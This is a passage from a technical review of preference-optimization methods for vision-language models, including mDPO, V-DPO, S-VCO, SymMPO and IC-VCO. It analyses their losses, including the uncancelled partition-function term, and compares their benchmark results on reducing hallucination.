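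On-policy sampling therefore reduces text-only cues but does not remove them. RLAIF-V's pairs come from one model, and the chosen response is longer in 45% of them, close to an even split. But the two responses in each pair differ much more than in VaPR, so other cues may remain. A direct test would be to train text-only reward models with on-policy and off-policy pairs for the same questions and compare their accuracy. No such test appears to have been published.

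Making on-policy responses very similar can remove text-only cues, but it can also remove the information about which answer fits the image, as happens when the two responses in a pair are duplicates. Wadhawan and colleagues found that 20% of the pairs from SIMA, a method in which the model generates and criticises its own answers, were duplicates. DPO's reward accuracy on this dataset was only about 50%.

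In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) create pairs of differing responses by changing the image. The model writes one response with an enlarged view of the relevant region and another with that region partly erased. For a second kind of pair, it answers once from the clear image and once from a noisy copy. Zhang, Li and colleagues call existing pairs "vision-agnostic" because they are built from differences in text. That description is too strong for RLHF-V, where people checked each answer against the photo, but it fits how little the images added in Li and colleagues' tests.

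The same model writes both responses, and the difference between them starts with what it could see. The text alone can still reveal the better response, because a model may write more vaguely about an image it can't see well. The better response is also generated with a special prompt or a different way of choosing words, and either could affect its style.

The source of the labels matters as well as the source of the responses. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, two Qwen3-VL models wrote several captions for each image, and automatic checks labelled them. A reward model retrained on these captions picked captions with 5.1 points less hallucination on CHAIR than the models' ordinary output. One round of DPO on a model's own pairs reduced hallucination by 3 to 6 points. Yet the retrained reward model scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the version it replaced, so its benchmark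 score was a poor guide to how well it picked accurate captions.

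## How do image-contrastive objectives make the image matter?

Even two carefully matched responses differ in their text, so a model may still learn which is better without using the image. An image-contrastive pair prevents this by pairing one response with two images, only one of which fits it. In mDPO, Wang and colleagues add this comparison to ordinary DPO, and several later methods use variations of it.

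### The mDPO loss

mDPO trains on the sum of three terms. With $m'$ for a degraded copy of the image and $c$ for a fixed value, which is zero by default, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(m,q,y_l)\big)}_{\text{ordinary DPO}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(m',q,y_w)\big)}_{\text{conditional}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w)-c\big)}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

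The first term is the usual comparison of two responses. The anchor is there because ordinary DPO often makes the chosen response less likely, and it pushes that response's reward above $c$. The conditional term keeps the question and the chosen response fixed and compares the two images. Written out, the difference inside it is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}.$$

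By default, $m'$ is a random crop of the original, so it lacks much of what the response describes. For the photo of the crowded street, the model has to assign the description with the umbrella a higher probability given the whole photo than given the crop. The reference model probably did this already, but that doesn't lower the loss, because both rewards measure change since the start of training. The conditional term therefore begins at 0.693 however well the model used images before.

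Objectives that compare two images have a theoretical weakness, because the partition function no longer cancels. Liu and colleagues call such objectives non-rigorous, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that the leftover term shifts the comparison by a different amount for each pair.

mDPO rules out a reward that ignores the image altogether, but it doesn't necessarily make the preference between responses depend on the image, which is the aim of the training. The rejected response does not appear in the conditional term at all. Suppose the model learns to make every detailed description less likely when it sees a crop, and that this lowers the rewards of both street descriptions by 3. The conditional term falls to 0.049. If the model has also learned a text margin of 3, the ordinary term is 0.049 too. Yet the margin between the two responses is 3 for both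 images, so the preference still doesn't depend on the image.

### What mDPO improves

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs, once with DPO and once with mDPO, keeping the other training settings the same. Each rate is the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench rate (%) | Object HalBench rate (%) | AMBER rate (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
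|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

mDPO hallucinated less on every benchmark, and its advantage for Bunny is much larger than the 0.17 points that ordinary DPO had added on MMHalBench. It also mentioned fewer of the objects that were really there, especially in Bunny's case. Experts who compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHalBench found mDPO's better or equally good in 89% of cases and DPO's better in 11%. The 89% includes ties, so it is not a win rate. mDPO also kept improving as the number of preference pairs grew, which ordinary DPO did not.

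Bunny scored 0.68 points higher per question with mDPO than with DPO, or about 65 points over the 96 questions. The twelve false-premise questions account for 32 of those points, and counting questions for another 12. mDPO did slightly worse than DPO on questions about attributes and surroundings.

The gain on false premises is consistent with a model that checks the image, but it could also come partly from disputing premises more often, whatever the image shows. That habit would not explain the improvement in counting, though twelve questions are too few to support a strong conclusion.

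### Which term does the work?

Wang and colleagues also trained Bunny without the conditional term, without the anchor and without either.

| Terms in the loss | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench rate (%) | Object HalBench rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and conditional | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| All three | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

The conditional term helps more than the anchor on both benchmarks, but more than half of the improvement on MMHalBench appears only when the two are combined. There, the conditional term alone adds 0.22 points and the anchor alone adds 0.08, while the two together add 0.68.

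One possible reason is that the model can lower the conditional term either by making the chosen response more likely for the original image or by making it less likely for the crop. The second way doesn't teach the model what to write for the original, and the anchor favors the first. But a gain of 0.22 is only about 21 rating points, and the experiment was not repeated with other random seeds, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. Object HalBench gives firmer evidence for the effect of the conditional term alone. The drop from 44.3% to 34.3% is about 30 fewer hallucinated descriptions out of 300.

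### Changing the image or the text comparison

Later methods use many of the same benchmarks, but their scores are not comparable across papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training scored 2.19 on MMHalBench in Wang and colleagues' tests, 1.97 in the V-DPO paper, and 2.78 in a paper on a method with several rejected images. The last paper used a different model as the judge. The spread of 0.81 is larger than most of the methods' improvements, so each method has to be compared with the baselines in its own paper.

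Jiang and colleagues' Modality-Fair Preference Optimization (MFPO) is the method closest to mDPO. Its image term has the same form, but the rejected image differs from the original only in regions that matter to the response. In the street example, MFPO would disturb the umbrella and leave the rest of the street intact. This makes the comparison more specific, because the two images no longer differ as broadly as a street and a blur. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, the image term accounted for about a fifth of the total drop in the hallucination rate on Object HalBench.

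CHiP, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps an image comparison like mDPO's but changes the text comparison. Ordinary DPO gives each response a single reward. CHiP also compares segments and single tokens, so that the training signal falls more heavily on the words that make a response wrong. In the description of the street with traffic, those words would be "car" and "truck".

With about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs, CHiP lowered LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 4.9%, compared with 11.0% for ordinary DPO. Its rates were also lower than DPO's on AMBER (24.5% against 38.9%) and MMHalBench (39.6% against 43.8%). In plots of the model's internal vectors, images were closer to their correct descriptions after CHiP than after DPO, and correct descriptions were further from hallucinated ones.

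These comparisons change both the image and text parts of the objective at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the images. The finer-grained text comparisons could reduce hallucination without making the model rely more on the image. A model can learn from text alone that "truck" tends to be wrong in descriptions of streets, and it learns this more efficiently from a token-level loss than from a loss on whole responses.

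### Rewarding what the image adds

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, build the image's contribution into the objective from which DPO derives its loss. They start from the ratio between a response's probability with the image and without it:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}.$$

The ratio is positive when the image makes the response more likely. V-DPO uses it as visual guidance, an idea from classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow their prompts more closely. It estimates the probability without the image by replacing the visual features with zeros. A setting $\gamma$ controls the strength of the guidance. At $\gamma=1$ the method is ordinary DPO, and lower values put more weight on what the image adds.

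V-DPO, which adds visual guidance to DPO, can train on response pairs or image-contrastive pairs. Xie and colleagues tested it on RLHF-V, which has only response pairs, and on a synthetic dataset with both kinds, in which an image generator had altered some of the pictures. On the synthetic data, V-DPO scored 2.36 on MMHalBench and ordinary DPO scored 2.12. Both methods trained on the same image pairs, so the visual guidance accounts for the difference. On RLHF-V, the benefit of the guidance was small, with scores of 2.16 for V-DPO and 2.08 for DPO.

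The ratio has a weakness as a training signal, because it can rise when a response becomes less likely without the image, even if its probability with the image does not change. It also depends on text-only probabilities from a changing model whose training examples all include images. When Xie and colleagues took these probabilities from the frozen starting model instead, the share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 6.6% to 6.3% with synthetic data and from 5.6% to 5.2% with RLHF-V. With too much guidance ($\gamma=0.03$) on the synthetic data, the model moved far from its starting point and its hallucination results got worse.

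The paper's most useful measurement concerns ordinary DPO as much as V-DPO. It tracks the gap between the log-probability of an accurate response and that of a hallucinated one. Training should widen this gap when the model sees the image, and any widening without the image comes from the text. The figures show how much each gap changed on response pairs.

| Gap between accurate and hallucinated response | DPO | V-DPO |
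|---|---|---|
| With the image | 18.54 | 19.17 |
| Without the image | 7.58 | 6.35 |
| With minus without | 11.25 | 11.10 |

Ordinary DPO strengthened a text-only preference, with a shift about 40% as large as the one with the image. But the part of the preference that depends on the image also grew, so DPO did not simply ignore the pictures on these pairs. Xie and colleagues point to V-DPO's smaller text-only shift as evidence that it relies less on language priors. The last row measures this reliance more directly and shows no advantage for V-DPO. The difference between the first two rows does not exactly equal the third, so small differences between the methods mean little.

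On image pairs, V-DPO widened the corresponding gap between a matching and a mismatched image by 11.01, compared with 9.37 for DPO. Without the images, the shift is necessarily zero because both sides of each pair have the same response.

### Making the comparison run both ways

mDPO, MFPO and CHiP always treat the original image as the preferred one. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces S-VCO, a method that gives each image its own correct response, so either image can be the preferred one. In the street example, the description with traffic, $y_l$, would be the correct response for the second photo, $m'$.

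Writing $\hat r(\varnothing,q,y)$ for the implicit reward without any image, the loss for the first response is

$$\mathcal{L}(m,y_w,m') = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(\varnothing,q,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,q,y_w)-\hat r(m',q,y_w)\big).$$

The first part, called "attend", rewards the model for making the response more likely with the matching image than with none. The second, called "reject", rewards it for making the response less likely with the contradicting image than with none. Each part can have its own value of $\beta$. S-VCO adds the same loss with the two images swapped and $y_l$ as the response, $\mathcal{L}(m',y_l,m)$, and leaves out the ordinary DPO term.

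The exchange closes the gap in mDPO's conditional term. The improvement in reward from $m'$ to $m$ for the first response, plus the improvement from $m$ to $m'$ for the second, is

$$\big[\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(m',q,y_w)\big]+\big[\hat r(m',q,y_l)-\hat r(m,q,y_l)\big] = M(m)-M(m').$$

This is the change in the preference margin between the two images, which the training is meant to produce. If the model only lowers both rewards for the second image by 3, the first bracket rises by 3, the second falls by 3 and the sum stays at zero. With equal values of $\beta$, this shift cannot lower the S-VCO loss. A general preference for hedged wording cannot lower it either, because each comparison involves only one response.

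Wu and colleagues motivate the no-image comparison with a surprising result. They took 1,000 pairs of contrasting images and, for each pair, measured a VLM's perplexity on a caption that matched only one of the images. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. On average, it was lowest with no image, higher with the contradicting image, and highest with the matching image. The style of the captions may explain part of this, since an image may make the model more likely to produce text longer than a short caption. Style does not explain why perplexity was lower with the contradicting image than with the matching one.

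S-VCO trains on MVC, a set of over 11,000 pairs of similar images with one important difference, such as a replaced object, another colour, a different count or swapped positions. GPT-4o turned the captions into questions and answers. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B. S-VCO improved the second model by more than 20% on hallucination benchmarks, about 10% on general benchmarks and 4% on benchmarks designed to test vision. Performance on ScienceQA, where images raise the model's score by only about 4%, fell slightly.

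The main comparison favours S-VCO in one respect, because S-VCO trained on MVC while the DPO and mDPO baselines trained on about 10,000 VLFeedback examples. This difference in data matters considerably. On the project page, Wu and colleagues report that DPO on MVC outperformed DPO on VLFeedback by about 7% on average for LLaVA-1.5, and that both DPO and mDPO improved more with MVC for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. They also found that removing the symmetry made S-VCO worse, so the loss contributes too.

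S-VCO's gains were larger on benchmarks where the starting model's score dropped more without the images, as we would expect if the model had learned to use images better. But on three of the most image-dependent benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHalBench, another language model grades free-form answers, so a change in how the model writes could also raise its scores.

### Several rejected images at once

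A single rejected image gives the model one difference to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a model trained against a photo of a green apple may learn to reject green things and still accept a pear. Their method, MISP-DPO, compares the original image with three others. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from two options to a larger set. If $d_i$ is the chosen response's reward with the original image minus its reward with the $i$-th rejected image, the image loss is

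$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{-d_i}\Big).$$

With three rejected images, the loss starts at $\log 4$, or 1.386, and falls to 0.139 when all three differences are 3. If the model separates two of the images from the original by 3 but treats the third like the original, the loss is still 0.742. About 91% of the remaining correction then comes from the third image, so the model keeps learning from a difficult rejection even when the others are easy.

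Li, Wang and colleagues combined the image loss with an ordinary DPO term. They took the rejected images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, and used a selection procedure to find ones that differ from the original in varied ways. They trained on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs and also ran DPO, mDPO, CHiP and a version of their own method with randomly chosen rejected images. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The questions in MMVP are about pairs of visibly different images that a CLIP encoder represents as nearly the same.

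| Training | MMHalBench rate (%) | HallusionBench accuracy (%) | POPE accuracy (%) | MMVP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 47.7 | 84.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 |
| mDPO | 49.8 | 47.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| CHiP | 34.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 | 52.3 |
| Random rejected images | 36.5 | 55.9 | 82.6 | 60.3 |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 63.0 |

MISP-DPO did best on most measures, but ordinary DPO did surprisingly well. It beat mDPO on three of the four measures and was only slightly behind on POPE. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO and MISP-DPO had the same MMHalBench hallucination rate, 11.5%, compared with 14.9% for mDPO and 16.7% for random rejected images. In these runs, adding an image comparison often didn't improve on ordinary DPO.

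The settings may have put mDPO at a disadvantage. Li, Wang and colleagues kept mDPO's original $\beta$ of 0.1 but used 0.5 for MISP-DPO, after finding that 0.1 made their own method worse. Wang and colleagues had tested the added terms more fairly by comparing DPO and mDPO with identical settings, but they used Silkie, where ordinary DPO achieves little. The chosen responses in RLHF-V correct specific false statements, so ordinary DPO may already learn from them much of what an image comparison could add.

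MISP-DPO's headline result, an average improvement of 30.09% for LLaVA-1.5, should also be read with caution. It is the mean of relative changes on nine measures, and more than a third of it comes from one HallusionBench measure that doubled from 12.3% to 24.8%. Ordinary DPO's average improvement is 21.13% by the same calculation.

### Making biased answers the rejected ones

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) targets over-reliance on one input, but its loss doesn't compare images. It weakens the image or the text while the model generates an answer, which forces the model to rely on the other input, and uses that answer as the rejected response. For example, an answer generated from a badly degraded street photo would contain whatever the model's prior makes likely on a street. DPO on such pairs then directly penalises the guesses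 this model makes from its prior.

Some of these automatic answers will be correct by luck, which makes the label wrong. The method therefore replaces the logarithmic loss with one that tolerates errors better. For a margin $M$ and a setting $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa = \frac{1-\sigma(M)^\kappa}{\kappa}.$$

As $\kappa$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss, and at $\kappa=1$ it is $1-\sigma(M)$. Training adjusts $\kappa$ to the estimated amount of noise. A pair with a margin of −3 has a weight in the update of 0.95 under the ordinary loss but about 0.05 at $\kappa=1$, so pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's ranking have little influence there. This protects against wrong labels, but it could also reduce the influence of correctly labelled pairs where the model's prior is strong, which are the pairs where using the image matters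 most. Because the two responses still differ in their text, a model can also learn to recognise the style of answers written from a weakened input.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer claims?

mDPO lowered Bunny's coverage on AMBER, so some of its improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. After ordinary DPO, 7.9% of the objects Bunny mentioned were invented, and 58.9% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object. If every mention carries the same independent risk of being invented, that corresponds to about eleven objects per description. Judging by its coverage and its share of invented objects, the mDPO model mentioned about 12% fewer. With 7.9% of mentions still invented, this alone would have lowered the share of descriptions containing an invented object to about 54%, but the actual share fell to 37.7%.

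Most of the improvement therefore comes from a lower share of invented objects, which fell from 7.9% to 4.9%. By the same estimate, the mDPO model mentioned about 9% fewer real objects and 45% fewer invented ones. The evidence is clearer for LLaVA-1.5, where mDPO lowered the hallucination rate from 34.7% to 24.5% compared with the model before preference training. Coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so shorter descriptions cannot account for the drop in hallucinations.

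A model could still hallucinate fewer objects without relying more on the image, by avoiding the objects that VLMs often hallucinate. AMBER's "Cog" score, which tracks these objects, fell from 4.8% to 2.4% for Bunny when mDPO replaced DPO, but hardly changed for LLaVA-1.5 (2.3% to 2.4%). Avoiding these objects may therefore explain part of Bunny's gain over DPO, but it is a poor explanation for LLaVA-1.5's gain.

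The average score on MMHalBench doesn't establish whether a model uses the image, because each evasive answer earns 3 points and a model that evaded every question would slightly beat mDPO's average of 2.96. Averages above 3 on a type of question are more informative, because evasion alone cannot produce them. Bunny with mDPO averaged 4.17 on false premises, 3.50 on counting and 3.25 on spatial relations.

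Other methods can reduce hallucination while making visual discrimination worse. In Li, Wang and colleagues' runs, CHiP cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on MMHalBench by 17 points but also lowered the model's accuracy on MMVP by more than 8 points. With synthetic data, a version of V-DPO that normalises the guided probabilities lowered the share of invented objects in descriptions from 6.6% to 6.2%. But its F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.5 to 83.1. With RLHF-V data, the share fell from 5.6% to 5.5% and the F1 score from 81.6 to 80.4.

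A model may sometimes be cautious because it is using the image. mDPO's conditional term makes a detailed description less likely when the model is given only a crop, which could train it to make fewer claims when less of the image is visible. Such a model would still describe a clear photo in as much detail as before, whereas a generally cautious model would give less detail for every image. Hallucination rates on ordinary photos are not enough to tell the two apart.

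## Is comparing rewards across two images valid under DPO?

mDPO's conditional term has the form of ordinary DPO with two images in place of two responses, but DPO's derivation doesn't cover that change, because the partition function no longer cancels. At the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Liu and colleagues presented Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization (SymMPO) as a method without this problem. Their algebra is right, but there is little evidence so far that the leftover term does much harm in training.

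### The term that does not cancel

The full reward is the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(m,q)$. If we subtract the reward for a second image $m'$ and keep the response fixed, we get

$$r(m,q,y_w)-r(m',q,y_w)=\underbrace{\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(m',q,y_w)}_{u}\;+\;\underbrace{\beta\log\frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}}_{c}.$$

The derivation therefore gives the loss $-\log\sigma(u+c)$, while mDPO uses $-\log\sigma(u)$. Text models have the same issue. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method trained on single responses has to learn the partition function explicitly.

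$\beta\log Z(m,q)$ roughly measures how much reward is available for an image, given what the reference model is likely to write. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, good descriptions have a reward of 3 and all others 0. If the reference model writes a good description 50% of the time for the whole street photo and 10% of the time for a crop, $\beta\log Z$ is 2.93 for the photo and 2.77 for the crop, so $c$ is only 0.16. But if a good description of the crop had a reward of only 1, because the crop shows little to describe, $c$ would be 2.16.

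Liu and colleagues show that a pair's weight in the update should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$ instead of $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training, $u$ is zero and mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the values of $c$ above, the weight would be 0.46 or 0.10. In the second case, the photo itself already explains most of the preference for the whole photo, which leaves less for the model to learn.

The update direction for a given pair stays the same, since training still pushes the model to make the response more likely for $m$ relative to $m'$. Leaving out $c$ is therefore like training on the right pairs with the wrong weights. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the model attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones, but they don't measure $c$ or test this prediction.

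They treat $c$ as constant during training. By contrast, *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, which raises the same objection, calls the partition term policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the model. The answer depends on which reward goes into $Z$. The hidden reward behind the annotators' choices is fixed, so its partition function is fixed too. If we insert the implicit reward instead, the sum is

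$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)=1,$$

and $\log Z$ is zero for every image throughout training. So mDPO compares implicit rewards correctly. The problem arises only if these are supposed to match the hidden reward, because mDPO then assumes that every image has the same amount of reward available. That is more plausible for two similar street photos than for a photo and a small crop of it.

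Other methods also leave the term out. In MISP-DPO, the method with three rejected images, Li and colleagues drop it before introducing the image comparison. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) describes $Z$ as a function of the image and the question, and then uses a two-image loss without it.

### Ranking the same responses in opposite orders

SymMPO gives the second image its own preferred response, as S-VCO does, but compares responses instead of images. Let $y_w'$ be the preferred response for $m'$. In the street example, $y_w$ is the description with the umbrella and $y_w'$ is the one with traffic. The model has to rank the umbrella description higher for the original photo and the traffic description higher for the photo with cars:

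$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w)-\hat r(m,q,y_w')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y_w')-\hat r(m',q,y_w)\big).$$

Each comparison uses only one image, so the partition function cancels. Writing $M$ for the margin of $y_w$ over $y_w'$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\log\big(1+e^{-M(m)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{M(m')}\big).$$

A model that has learned only from the text has the same margin $d$ for both images. Its loss is

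$$\log(1+e^{-d})+\log(1+e^{d}).$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(d)-\sigma(-d)$, which is negative for $d<0$ and positive for $d>0$, so the loss has its minimum, 1.386, at $d=0$. For the earlier text-only model with a margin of 3, the losses on the two street photos are 0.049 and 3.049, which add up to about 3.10. Memorising the responses doesn't help either, because each one is preferred once and rejected once. A text-only reward model would rank exactly half of these pairs correctly, compared with about nine in ten in the common preference datasets.

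Text preference also earns nothing once the model has begun to use the image. Let $T$ be the average of the two margins and $V$ half the difference between them, so that $M(m)=T+V$ and $M(m')=T-V$. The loss is then

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(V+T)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-(V-T)}\big).$$

For any value of $V$, this is smallest when $T=0$, and it falls as $V$ grows. It drops below 1.386 only if the model learns a preference that changes with the image.

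The full SymMPO loss doesn't have this property, because it also includes an ordinary DPO term and an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SymMPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The DPO term compares $y_w$ with a separate rejected response, $y_l$, only for the original image. Since $y_l$ doesn't appear in the symmetric pair, the model can still lower the total loss by using a text-only cue to distinguish $y_l$ from $y_w$. Liu and colleagues limit such cues by having one language model, DeepSeek-V3, write both responses, using correct claims about the image for $y_w$ and incorrect ones for $y_l$.

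### The margin-consistency term

Liu and colleagues choose a second image that closely resembles the original. They reason that the preferred response should then win by a similar amount for each image, and they penalise the squared difference between the two amounts. In the notation above, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=\left(\frac{M(m)+M(m')}{\beta}\right)^2=\frac{4T^2}{\beta^2}.$$

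The term is divided by $\beta$ because their formula uses log ratios without the factor $\beta$. They present the term as a way to balance the two margins, but it also directly penalizes text preference. With $\beta=0.1$ and a text margin of 3, the term equals 3,600, or 0.36 after multiplying by their weight of $\gamma=0.0001$.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. All the trained versions used the same 21,400 image-question pairs. For $m'$, SymMPO used the most similar other image in the dataset, as measured by CLIP. The AMBER column gives accuracy on yes/no questions.

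| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench rate (%) | Object HalBench rate (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | HallusionBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 71.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 2.44 | 49.0 | 12.9 | 71.3 | 40.2 |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 50.0 | 19.9 | 80.6 | 42.8 |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7 | 19.5 | 82.6 | 44.3 |
| SymMPO without symmetric pairs | 2.53 | 50.0 | 18.1 | 81.7 | 43.2 |
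| SymMPO without margin term | 2.40 | 54.2 | 21.1 | 82.0 | 44.5 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on all five measures, and again with the 13-billion-parameter model, but mostly by small margins. On AMBER, mDPO gained 9.3 points over DPO, and SymMPO added another 2.0. On Object HalBench, SymMPO and mDPO both did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues blame the automatic captions behind their data, which describe scenes in too little detail. But the DPO run relied on the same captions, so this doesn't explain why DPO did better.

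Without the margin term, SymMPO still compares responses in a way consistent with DPO's theory. This version did much worse than mDPO on MMHalBench but better on AMBER and HallusionBench, so a consistent comparison alone was not clearly better than mDPO's inconsistent one.

The MMHalBench results also seem unstable. Adding the margin term at a tenth of the weight finally chosen raised the score from 2.40 to 2.70, although at that weight a text margin of 3 would add only 0.036 to the loss. Liu and colleagues also chose SymMPO's weights and learning rate by comparing results on these benchmarks but report no such search for mDPO, which gives SymMPO an advantage of unknown size.

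### Putting both images in one prompt

In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), which *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* introduced at the ICML 2026 conference, shows the model both images at once. The question ends with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Write $q_m$ for the question with an instruction to use $m$, and $q_{m'}$ for the question with an instruction to use $m'$. The main loss is

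$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r([m,m'],q_m,y_w)-\hat r([m,m'],q_m,y_w')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r([m,m'],q_{m'},y_w')-\hat r([m,m'],q_{m'},y_w)\big).$$

The responses in each comparison share the same two images and instruction, so the partition function cancels. The instruction reverses the preference order of the responses, so always preferring the same text doesn't help here either. The images appear in random order, which keeps the model from always favouring one position.

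Models usually get a single image in practice, so IC-VCO has a second branch that ranks the two responses with only one image in the prompt. When applied to each of the two images, this branch has the same form as SymMPO's symmetric pair.

A distillation term connects the branches by using the model's own two-image judgement as a target for its single-image judgement. For example, if the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 when it sees both images and 0.6 when it sees one, training pulls the 0.6 towards 0.9. The term is off if the two-image probability is 0.5 or lower, or if the single-image probability is already the higher of the two.

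The model ranked the training pairs correctly more often with both images in view than with one throughout training, which gave distillation a useful signal. Late in training, its two-image accuracy was 8.4 points higher when the target image came second, but the difference was only 0.6 points for the single-image branch. Distillation contributed little to the final result. In runs on a second dataset, made by editing photos, removing distillation lowered the overall score from 63.35 to 63.04. Removing the whole single-image branch lowered the score to 62.69, so most of what the model learned from two-image prompts carried over without that branch.

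### IC-VCO against the other methods

For the main comparison, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B was trained on 21,400 symmetric samples, with second images from a text-to-image generator. Every method started from a model that had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The overall score is the average of five benchmarks: HallusionBench, AMBER, CRPE (objects and their relations), R-Bench (corrupted images) and BLINK (fourteen visual perception tasks). The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out BLINK.

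| Training | Overall | BLINK | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 45.13 | 62.64 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 44.93 | 64.17 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 45.19 | 64.71 |
| SymMPO variant | 61.50 | 44.88 | 65.65 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 44.87 | 65.83 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 48.93 | 66.31 |

The SymMPO variant lacks the ordinary DPO term, which would have needed an extra rejected response for each image.

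IC-VCO beat the runner-up, mDPO, by 1.19 points, but about two thirds of that lead comes from BLINK. Some BLINK questions show several images at once, and IC-VCO was the only method here trained on prompts with two images, which may explain part of its gain. On the other four benchmarks, it led mDPO by about half a point. With another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, its overall lead was only 0.26 points over the next-best method, S-VCO, which compares rewards across images.

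The partition-function objection does not easily explain these results. mDPO, with its mismatched image term, scored 1.32 points higher than DPO and about the same as the SymMPO variant. The DPO result is especially informative because the dataset has only two responses per sample, each correct for one of the images. The researchers split every sample into two for DPO, so it apparently also saw each response win once and lose once. If so, DPO in this table has the same loss as SymMPO's symmetric pairs, which means that its partition functions cancel and that favoring a response based on text alone does not lower the loss. Yet DPO scored lower than every other trained method in the table.

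This doesn't prove that mDPO's image comparison caused its lead over DPO, because mDPO also has an anchor and it is unclear whether the DPO run had one. In the runs with edited photos, removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered its score by 2.2 points, more than mDPO's lead over DPO. The SymMPO variant has an anchor, so it is the fairer comparison, and mDPO shows no visible harm from its mismatch there.

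### The mismatch test

The IC-VCO researchers also tried to measure the effect of the mismatch directly. A symmetric sample has four rewards, one for each combination of image and response. DPO compares the two responses for each image. The researchers kept the same four rewards but instead compared the two images for each response. This lowered the overall score by 1.97 points with the generated images and by 0.56 points with the edited ones.

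Comparing images instead of responses brings in the partition functions and also removes any direct training on which response is better for a given image. Suppose a model has a text margin of $T=3$ and an image part of $V=1$. Its margin is 4 for the original street photo and 2 for the photo with cars, so it wrongly prefers the umbrella description for the second photo. The loss that compares responses is about 2.15, most of it from this error. If the image part is split evenly between the two responses, the loss that compares images is only 0.63, whatever the value of $T$. Training on image comparisons alone therefore does nothing to correct the text preference, and the scores could fall even if $c$ were zero.

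Liu and colleagues make this point themselves as a separate criticism, which they call indirect preference supervision. It also means the test doesn't reproduce mDPO, which adds the image comparison to the response comparison instead of replacing it.

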